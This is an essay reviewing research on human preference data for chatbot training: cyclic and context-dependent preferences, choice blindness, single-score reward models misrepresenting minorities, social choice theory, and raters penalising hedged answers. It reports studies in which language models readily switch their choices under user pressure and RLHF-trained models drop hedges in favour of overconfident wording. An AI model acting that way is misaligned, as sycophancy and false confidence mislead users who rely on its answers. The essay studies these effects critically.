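Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, partly restored Tversky's conclusion. They compared transitive models with models that predict cycles, using his data and four replications with a total of 116 participants. They found strong support for models with majority cycles in 35% of participants, and for models that break the limit above in 23%. Changing moods could produce the first result but not the second, so 23% is the better estimate of how many people had real cycles. But Tversky designed the gambles to produce cycles, so this figure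 doesn't show how common cycles are among ordinary chatbot answers. Still, some developers treat the question as settled. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, cite Tversky's paper as evidence that human preferences are often cyclic, and build a model that can represent cycles.

To find out, developers would need the same rater to judge every pair among three or more answers to one prompt, many times over. They would have to put other tasks in between so that she doesn't repeat choices from memory, and shuffle the pairs so that no pair is always judged on a bad day. They should also let her call two answers equal, because a forced choice between equals looks like inconsistency, and record her circumstances so that they can add any that matter to the prompt.

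Noise around a stable score would then produce majority choices in a consistent order. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, any cycles in single rounds would be equally likely to run in either direction. Changing moods could produce majority cycles, but only within the limit. A real cycle would keep running in the same direction while her circumstances stayed the same, and a strong enough one would break the limit. A dataset with one judgement per pair can't distinguish between these three explanations.

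### Framing and choice blindness

How a question is asked can also change which option people prefer. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) studied people who choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. They attribute this to people giving payoffs more weight when they name a price than when they choose. Raters who mark answers out of ten might likewise weigh qualities differently from raters who pick the better of two, and the two methods would then produce different scores for the same answers.

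Even the position of an option can affect whether people prefer it. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Developers can cancel out this effect by randomising which answer appears on which side. To do the same for the wording of a question, they would first have to decide which wordings mean the same thing.

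In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and then explained some of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected in only 9% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. When the page instead showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

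Psychologists call this choice blindness. It is good evidence that a rater's explanation can be made up afterwards, so developers shouldn't rely on explanations to check whether a choice was sound. It does not show that 91% of the choices were arbitrary, because participants made each choice with both answers in view, and the swap came later, when they could no longer compare them. In ordinary RLHF, the first click goes into the dataset. The 91% also includes people who suspected something but kept quiet, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps at some point.

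Wu also had 15 language models choose between two answers, then told them they had picked the one they rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. But when Wu reported their choice correctly, said the other answer was much better and suggested they reconsider, the median model switched in 91% of trials. Replacing human raters with models therefore doesn't guarantee stable choices.

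In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing the labels of close pairs did far more damage than reversing those of clear ones. These results show that developers could overlook many bad labels, but the experiment with human raters did not measure how many real datasets contain.

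### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers argue that a person whose preferences don't shift can still have no ranking of some options. They usually cite Ruth Chang's work on incomparability. Bowling and colleagues cite it on the virtues of justice and mercy, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite it on choices where we don't have enough reason to call either option better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give their own example of a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

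Such a gap is different from a tie. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to draft a letter to her estranged father. One draft is honest and the other is kind, and she can't say that either is better. The chatbot then fixes a clumsy sentence in the honest draft. If the two drafts had been tied, this small improvement would make her prefer the honest one, so if she still can't choose, they were not tied. But any score that ranks the improved draft above the original honest draft must also rank the kind draft either below the improved version or above the original, and she holds neither preference.

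Whether this matters depends on what the chatbot does with the score. If it has to send one letter and neither is worse, a score that favours one does little harm. But it would be better to show her both drafts or ask what she hopes the letter will do, and the chatbot can't tell from two nearly equal scores whether she is indifferent or torn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score is often adequate in narrow settings without sharp dilemmas, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, where people are willing to trade one value against another.

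### Are preferences the wrong target?

Their main argument is that people construct preferences from reasons and values in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as helpfulness and honesty, then weighs those judgements against one another as far as the context allows, and finally decides. A reward model learns only from the decisions, so it may not predict how the same person would weigh the same values in another context. Raters who judge how well an answer follows instructions have not judged what would be good for the user over a year.

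Preferences also change as people learn, adapt to what is available or deliberately take up a new way of life. A system that serves someone's current preferences may change them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose chatbot should try to be a good assistant, by standards that the people affected have negotiated, rather than try to satisfy whatever its user or raters happen to prefer.

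This is a strong argument against treating a rater's choice as conclusive evidence of what is good, but a weaker one against using a single score. Somebody still has to judge whether an answer meets the standard of a good assistant, and a reward model could learn to score answers by that judgement. A preference that a person constructs can also be stable, since someone who applies the same reasons in the same way will reach the same result each time.

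If goals are separate from behaviour, as Bowling and colleagues hold, inconsistent choices do not show inconsistent goals. A rater who wants the most accurate answer may pick the wrong one because she is tired or because it has tidier headings, and one score could still capture her goal. But developers who infer her goal from her choices need a way to tell which choices are mistakes.

Asking a rater may not settle whether a cycle in their choices is a mistake or a real preference. When Tversky showed one of his students the cycle in his choices between applicants, the student said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." Tversky then explained the rule of ignoring small differences in ability, and the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices" and said he had probably made some decisions that way.

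## What is lost when one score is fitted to many people?

A group can have circular preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their bread won't rise, and three raters rank a brief answer, a thorough one and a friendly one.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brief | Thorough | Friendly |
| Ben | Thorough | Friendly | Brief |
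| Cai | Friendly | Brief | Thorough |

Ana and Cai prefer the brief answer to the thorough one, Ana and Ben prefer the thorough one to the friendly one, and Ben and Cai prefer the friendly one to the brief one. A single score can reproduce any one rater's ranking, but not all three majority preferences. This circular pattern is called a Condorcet cycle in social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions.

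Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, calculate how badly a score fits such a cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-to-one majority corresponds to a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. Score gaps around a cycle must sum to zero, because the cycle starts and ends at the same answer, but these three sum to 2.08. The closest fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50–50 split for every pair.

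Dong and colleagues also cite a proof that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows, but this requires many answers as well as many raters. If all rankings are equally likely, three raters produce a majority cycle among three answers 5.6% of the time, and the figure levels off at just under 9% for very large groups. Shared tastes can also rule out cycles. For example, an odd number of raters can't produce a cycle if they disagree only about length and each prefers answers closer to her ideal length.

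### When the score overrules the majority

One score can misrepresent a group even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, and everyone prefers B to C, so the majority order is A, B, C. But if developers sample every pair equally often and fit a Bradley–Terry model, B gets the highest score.

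| Comparison | Raters' choices | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores are about 1.5 for B, 1.0 for A and 0 for C. The fit makes each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equal to its actual one. B scores higher than A because it wins 72.5% of the time on average (45% against A and 100% against C), while A wins 55%. Training then magnifies the difference. Suppose the base model gives the three answers equally often and the optimisation pressure β is 5, which is 0.2 in the notation of papers that multiply the KL penalty by β. The best policy then gives B 93% of the time, although most raters prefer A to B.

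This result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If developers leave C out, the fit puts A ahead of B by 0.2, even though no rater has changed her mind. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts choosing which answers to show as part of "ballot design", along with the instructions to raters and the format of the comparison.

B may still be the better answer, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of raters rank A last. But developers who use the standard method get this compromise without deciding that they want it.

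### The Borda count and hidden context

Ranking answers by their average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers in the same order. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

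The term "hidden context" refers to anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. This includes changes in a rater's circumstances and which rater made each choice.

The main example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks its users, most of whom come from well-off families, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users find the information a slight nuisance and lose 1 unit of usefulness each, while the other 20% gain 50 units each. Including it would then gain 9.2 units per user on average. But 80% of users choose to leave it out, so the reward model learns to score answers that include it lower than answers that don't.

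If the information were worth only 2 units to the low-income students, leaving it out would be better on average, but the users would make exactly the same choices, so comparisons alone can't distinguish the two situations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank answers by their average usefulness. They also show that the Bradley–Terry fit does get this ranking right when hidden context changes the usefulness of every answer by independent random amounts with the same distribution. The grant information doesn't meet this condition, because it matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

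The fit can also go wrong when every majority prefers the option with the higher average value. In the 55–45 example, the larger group might value A at 10 units, B at 1 and C at 0, while the smaller group values A at 0, B at 2 and C at 1. The averages are then 5.5 for A, 1.45 for B and 0.45 for C. The majorities rank the options in the same order, but the fit still puts B first.

The Borda count limits the influence of strong feelings, because ranking an answer one place higher adds the same amount to its score whether the difference matters greatly to the rater or barely at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

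Fitting one score to many people also gives raters a reason to lie. If everyone in the 55% group falsely ranks B last, B's average win rate falls from 72.5% to 45%, C's rises to 50%, and their favourite, A, wins with 55%. Paid raters who never use the chatbot have little reason to do this. The risk is greater when a company trains on feedback from its own users.

Developers can create hidden context through the instructions they give raters. In a dataset that Anthropic released, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained separate reward models on each kind of comparison and another on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

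| Training data | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Accuracy at predicting the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model was trained on ratings given under both instructions, but the data didn't show which instruction each rater had followed. Developers can easily add this missing context because they know which instruction they gave, but they usually don't know a rater's income or values.

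### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

Raters in the InstructGPT project disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. Raters can disagree without being careless. *Diverging Preferences* (2025), cited by Saravanan, Salla and Kota in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), found that they often disagree because the task is underspecified, they like different styles, or one of the answers is a refusal. A request for "a toast for Sam", for example, is underspecified because raters can't tell whether Sam is getting married or retiring.

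Saravanan and colleagues show that a record of anonymous choices reveals little about why raters split between two answers. If the split is 50–50, half the raters may firmly prefer each answer, all of them may be choosing at random, or they may think the answers are equally good and choose one only because they have to. These cases call for different responses. Developers might give each half of the raters what it prefers, average out the noise, or ask the user for more information.

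Asking each rater the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from noise:

(disagreement between different raters) − (disagreement of raters with themselves) = τ/2

τ measures how much raters' stable preferences differ, from 0 if they are all the same to 1 if half of the raters always choose one answer and half always choose the other. If different raters disagreed 27% of the time and individual raters contradicted themselves 10% of the time, τ would be 0.34. Both figures have to come from the same raters and questions, and the formula assumes that raters don't repeat their first choice from memory. To find out how often raters choose an answer when they consider the two tied or don't want to rank them, researchers have to let them decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data.

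Even an unlimited number of raters isn't enough to reveal how their preferences differ if each makes only one choice between two answers. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with two equally large groups that have opposite tastes. If one group prefers formal answers as strongly as the other prefers casual ones, raters split 50–50 on every pair, as they would if nobody cared about formality.

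Offering a third option can show whether raters are divided or indifferent. Suppose they choose between a formal, a neutral and a casual answer. One group prefers formal answers and the other casual ones, and each group's scores fall by 2 at each step away from its favourite style. Under the three-option version of the Bradley–Terry model, only 12% of raters choose the neutral answer, compared with one third if nobody cares about style. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an econometrics theorem showing that such choices identify the full mix of tastes if rewards are weighted sums of known features, the answers vary enough, and the answers a rater sees are unrelated to her tastes. Many varied comparisons from each rater would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward model.

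Offering users a third option improved predictions only modestly in a simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues. The simulated users had three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each user made one choice. The algorithm sorts users into groups and trains a model for each group. When users chose between two options, it predicted the choices of the two opposed personalities with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. With three options, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both, but it fell slightly for the third personality, from 65.1% to 63.4%.

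### What happens to minorities

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves what it calls an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. The result starts from the arithmetic of pooling groups. If 20% of raters choose a brief answer over a long one 90% of the time, and the other 80% do so 30% of the time, the pooled rate is 42%. That is 48 percentage points from the minority's rate but only 12 from the majority's. Each group's distance from the pooled rate is the 60-point difference between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of raters.

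Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on how far the pooled reward model's parameters, φ, are from the parameters φ_u that would fit group u:

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

A theoretical result shows that a policy trained on a single reward fitted to all raters' pooled choices does worse, by a group's own standards, than one trained for that group alone. The guaranteed loss is greater for groups that make up a smaller share of the raters and have more distinctive preferences. The result assumes a fixed number of groups and rewards that are linear in features of limited size. It also assumes that one reward reproduces the pooled choices exactly, which is impossible in the 55–45 example.

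If two groups want different things, no single policy can be best for both. The same would be true of a policy trained on a vector reward, or of a person who had to send everyone the same reply, so the "impossibility" is less dramatic than it sounds.

Experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues show losses that a single score could have avoided. In one, 80% of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. RLHF with a single reward produced positive reviews but did not favor short ones. A review can be both short and positive, so one score could have rewarded both qualities. The researchers got such reviews by training for whichever group was worse off.

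In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different preferences. The reward model's accuracy for one group fell steeply as that group's share shrank.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With a two-to-one majority, the model already predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would. The drop would probably be smaller with real groups, because simulated raters follow their instructions closely, while real people differ from others in their own group and often agree with the other group.

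### Can a score overrule everyone?

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward models against two standards from social choice theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow the majorities whenever the majorities form a ranking that the reward model can produce. The Bradley–Terry fit in the 55–45 example violates pairwise majority consistency however flexible the reward model is, but it can't violate Pareto optimality if the model can give every answer any score.

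Real reward models compute scores from features of the answers, so they don't have this freedom. Ge and colleagues prove that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting it with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can violate both standards. The fitted model can score one answer higher even when every rater prefers the other.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens using an example with only one rater. Put in terms of chatbot answers, the reward is a weighted sum of detail and warmth, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. The rater cares ten times as much about warmth as about detail. She compares a plain answer, one with one unit more detail, and one with 0.01 more warmth but 0.01 less detail. She ranks the detailed answer first, the slightly warmer one second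 and the plain one last. Two of the three comparisons involve the large difference in detail, so the fitted reward puts almost all its weight on detail to predict them confidently. It then scores the slightly warmer answer below the plain one.

The problem can arise even if developers don't impose that limit. When raters disagree about a pair of responses, a large score gap in either direction makes some of their choices very improbable under the model, so disagreement keeps the weights small.

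Hundreds of raters rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy focus mainly on systems in which the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and each principle votes on every pair of answers. In such a system, an answer could be worse than another by every principle and still score higher.

A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee unanimity either. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of fixed width. But their polynomial counterexample needs more answers as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The proofs show that a bad case exists for each size of model, but they don't show that such cases are common for reward models built on large language models.

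Changing the data or the fitting method can help. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy restore Pareto optimality in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all differences between answers evenly, though the fitted reward can still fail the majority standard. Ge and colleagues design a rule based on how many other answers each answer beats by a majority. Their rule meets both standards if a linear reward can represent each rater's ranking.

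That condition can easily fail. If the only feature is length, a linear reward can favour short answers or long ones but never medium ones. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) therefore add a separate correction to each answer's score and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy both standards. If the majorities form a cycle, they drop enough majorities to break the cycle. But the corrections exist only for answers in the training data, so a deployed model has to score new answers without them. On a dataset of real preferences, their linear model without corrections had 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit, so most remained.

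### Do richer features help?

Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first arises because the model can't distinguish certain answers. The second remains even when it can, because no set of scores fits the pooled choices. They argue that richer features reduce the first part but tend to increase the second, because distinguishing more answers reveals cycles in the choices, such as A being preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

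In the bread example, a model that can't distinguish the brief answer from the friendly one has to predict 50% for that pair, although two thirds of the raters prefer the friendly one. Better features let the model distinguish all three answers, but the best fit to the cycle still predicts 50% for every pair. The total error is the same, but it now comes from fitting one score to a cycle instead of from inadequate features.

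Dong and colleagues report that in experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. A likely reason is that models with more features are harder to fit well with limited data. Extra features can't make the best possible fit worse, since a model can always ignore them. So the result is a reason to choose the number of features carefully, but it doesn't show that a reward model with fewer features represents people better.

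### Does every method have this problem?

Defenders of reward models can reply that any system that returns one answer must combine people's preferences somehow. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher. No one person's preferences can always determine the group's. The group's order for any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates the last condition, as the effect of removing C showed. Majority voting on each pair meets all three but sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

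Arrow's theorem also applies to a committee of people, or to a vector reward that must produce one ranking. Different reasonable rules also choose different answers. The table applies four such rules to the 55–45 example, using the same values for each answer as before.

| Rule | What it needs to know | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in each pair | Raters' choices | A |
| Borda count | Raters' choices | B |
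| Highest average usefulness | How much each answer is worth to each group | A |
| Best result for the worse-off group | How much each answer is worth to each group | B |

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single policy serves different types of user best if it maximises their average reward, but acknowledges that this requires extra information about the raters. The average is also sensitive to that information. If A were worth 2 units to the larger group instead of 10, B would win under this rule too.

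*Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, concludes that every technical choice in preference learning is also a choice of values, and that developers can only decide whether to make it consciously. This is a good answer to anyone who blames the single score for the fact that people disagree. It is a weaker defence of the usual practice, in which the rule for combining preferences follows from a standard loss function and a sampling scheme that developers may have picked for convenience. Developers could at least state which rule they use and check how it affects smaller groups.

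A chatbot doesn't always have to give everyone the same answer. Arrow's theorem is about forming a single group ranking, so it doesn't rule out giving Ana a brief answer and Ben a thorough one, if the chatbot knows who is asking or can find out what they want.

Pooling makes more sense when raters judge a matter of fact. Ge and colleagues note that the method behind the Bradley–Terry fit suits cases where people make noisy estimates of a common truth. If three raters each spot the correct answer 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time, and more raters would do better. But if most raters make the same mistake, for instance because the wrong answer sounds more certain, adding more of them won't correct it.

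## Do human raters reward confidence over correctness?

People who say that raters reward confidence over correctness may mean that raters like an assertive style, that they dislike hedging, or, more seriously, that they choose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one. The first two claims differ because most answers contain neither hedges nor boosters, and a rater may dislike "I'm not sure" without liking "I'm certain". Researchers have found direct evidence in preference data that raters dislike hedging, but mixed evidence that they like an assertive style. None of the studies below asked raters to choose between a confident wrong answer and a hedged correct one.

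### Raters report fewer errors in assertive answers

For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo recruited crowdworkers to judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition or refusing a reasonable request. The researchers kept the groups apart because looking for errors changes what people notice. When they also asked the error-checkers for overall scores, those scores followed the errors more closely than the first group's did.

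The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresenting information in the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the experiment probably could not have detected an effect. A model trained on these scores would do better by guessing than by declining to answer, although some raters may have given a wrong text a high score because they did not notice the mistake.

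The error-checkers did not judge facts in isolation either. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired a prompt with a text written for a different one. The checkers reported more factual errors in the mismatched texts, even though their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their judgement of each kind of error.

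A second experiment tested whether confident wording has a similar effect. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". They also used instructions to write in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 new texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of these themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

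| Instruction to the model | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% of texts | 12.5% of texts |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The same was true of misrepresentations of the prompt, which crowdworkers reported in 2.6% of assertive texts and the researchers found in 19.3%. The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, so they could have found many of these mistakes. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, which gave them little reason to spend long on each pair.

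The researchers' own figures are less certain than they look. Their 300 texts covered five instructions, so 24.6% is about 14 texts and 12.5% about six. They also served as the experts in their own experiment and knew what they hoped to find. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so the instruction changed the content as well as the tone. But the crowdworkers rated many more texts, and they reported errors three times as often in cautious texts as in assertive ones. If they were right, assertive texts would contain far fewer errors, and the researchers found no sign of this.

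Hosking and colleagues also had a third group rate how assertive each text was. These ratings correlated at 0.68 with the overall quality scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. This is weaker evidence that raters reward confidence than it seems, because the question was "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a good answer is usually persuasive. Instructing the models to be cautious also made them less useful, raising refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater who gives this a low score may be objecting to the missing recipe, not the tone. The researchers say they cannot tell whether assertiveness makes texts seem better or good texts seem more assertive.

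### Do raters like boosters or dislike hedges?

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for particular phrases instead of asking people to rate tone. They collected 76 boosters and 105 hedges from language model output, then searched for such phrases in four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, that had been used to train a publicly available reward model.

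| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Boosters | 2.72% | 2.95% |

The chosen texts contained slightly fewer boosters than the rejected ones, which suggests that raters did not favor boosters. Half of the texts in the dataset were chosen, compared with about 47% of those with a hedge and 48% of those with a booster. These two figures barely differ, so the case for a specific dislike of hedging depends on comparisons between the different kinds of wording. Raters chose hedged texts 8% less often than texts with boosters, and 9% less often than plain texts, which contain neither. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with boosters.

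Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty. The pattern of choices supports this, but "bias" implies that the hedged texts deserved to win more often, and the researchers did not compare texts of equal accuracy. That probably matters, because hedged answers were less accurate in another part of their study. When nine language models answered four-option multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express certainty or doubt, answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges only 32%.

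The researchers also tested the reward model itself, using questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" It gave plain replies an average score of 4.03, replies with boosters 0.82 and replies with hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.88 means that a plain reply would beat a hedged one more than 99% of the time, a far stronger preference than the raters had shown. But the replies in this test stopped before naming a city, so the model was scoring fragments such as "I think it's" rather than the complete answers that raters compare. The test is good evidence that the model penalises hedges, but not of the size of the penalty in a normal answer.

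Zhou and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, the base models used more hedges than boosters, while the versions trained with RLHF used more boosters than hedges. Training could cause this reversal just by removing hedges, even though raters don't favor boosters. For example, if a base model hedges in 30 of 100 answers and uses boosters in 20, removing two thirds of the hedges and none of the boosters would leave it using boosters twice as often as hedges.

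### Users trust plain answers too

A chatbot that stops hedging would do less harm if users didn't assume that a plain answer meant it was sure. To find out whether they assume this, Zhou and colleagues invented a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries, with an AI agent called Marvin. In the first version, 25 participants saw only the beginning of each reply and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin 89% of the time when the reply began with an expression of certainty, 86% when it was plain and 9.5% when it began with a hedge.

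Dropping "I'm not sure" from an answer therefore has almost the same effect on users as adding "I'm certain". Raters' penalty on hedges matters more than their lack of preference for phrases that express certainty, because a chatbot can sound authoritative without claiming to be sure.

In three other versions, new groups of 25 players played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether Marvin had been right. Players earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin used boosters only for correct answers and hedges only for wrong ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time.

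Players' decisions suffered for longer when Marvin was overconfident than when he was underconfident. In the overconfident version, he gave five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds. Players made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time in the remaining 30, although his wording was reliable again. When he instead hedged five correct answers, players were right 66% of the time at first and 98% of the time afterwards.

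The groups were small, all the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove people who weren't trying. A follow-up, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), found that participants relied too much on answers with boosters in every language it tested. The models' wording varied more between languages. In Japanese, for example, when GPT-4o expressed a level of confidence, it mostly used hedges.

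People can rely less on a hedged answer and still prefer it. A player who looks up a capital after reading "I'm not sure" has used the hedge as intended, and may be grateful for it. These experiments show why it matters if chatbots stop hedging, but they don't show that the same people would have voted against the hedged answer.

### Which qualities predict a rater's choice?

Researchers need to know how accurate each answer is to separate raters' liking for confidence from their liking for accuracy. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* tried to separate the two using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, comparison data released by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 qualities, including which was more truthful, which was more assertive and which agreed better with the user. The researchers then estimated how each quality affected the raters' choices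 when the others were equal.

Raters were more likely to choose an answer if it agreed with the user, was truthful or sounded assertive, but no single quality changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. In some versions of the analysis, assertiveness had a larger effect than agreement. Raters therefore appear to like an assertive style even when the answer is no more truthful, though they also like truthfulness for its own sake.

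This conclusion depends on GPT-4's ability to tell which answer was more truthful. If the assertive answers were more accurate in ways that GPT-4 missed, a preference for accuracy would look like a preference for confidence. The assertiveness question given to GPT-4 also described assertive answers as ones that "may not adequately express nuance", so some of the effect could come from raters disliking qualifications, which is closer to the dislike of hedging that Zhou and colleagues describe.

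Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, identified qualities from the data instead of choosing them in advance. They trained a small neural network to describe the difference between two answers using a few recurring features, and had a language model put each feature into words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. Features related to confidence had different effects in different datasets.

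| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 point |

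The subject of the conversation probably explains some of this. PRISM contains conversations about values, and a user who asks about abortion may not want a chatbot to take a side. But answers that declined to give personal opinions on controversial topics lost 14 points with the same raters, who seem to have wanted a chatbot to discuss the question without settling it for them. On Reddit, people often ask for advice and may be glad of a clear recommendation.

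The result for HH-RLHF supports the claim that raters dislike hedging, but the feature covers both uncertain answers, such as "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain," and deflections, such as "That's a tough one! What do you think?" If raters disliked only the deflections, the feature as a whole could still count against a response. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results cannot show whether raters put confidence ahead of correctness.

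These studies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because three of them use the same dataset, HH-RLHF. The sycophancy analysis is based on it, Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in it and three other datasets, and Movva and colleagues found their clearest result against uncertainty in it. Its raters were crowdworkers comparing the output of models from 2022 or earlier. Users of current chatbots may dislike hedging less than these raters did.

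*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared human choices with those of three language models acting as judges. Humans tended to vote against answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes "rather than flexibility or embracing uncertainty", whereas all three models favoured such answers. This doesn't contradict the findings about hedges, because embracing uncertainty is an attitude to life rather than an admission that an answer may be wrong. The result is a reason to check whether model judges share human tastes before using them to replace human raters.

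### Style in public votes

Arenas are websites where anyone can type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The operators use the votes to rank models, often with the Bradley–Terry formula. Unlike crowdworkers, the voters ask their own questions and want the answers, so their votes are a useful check on results from paid raters.

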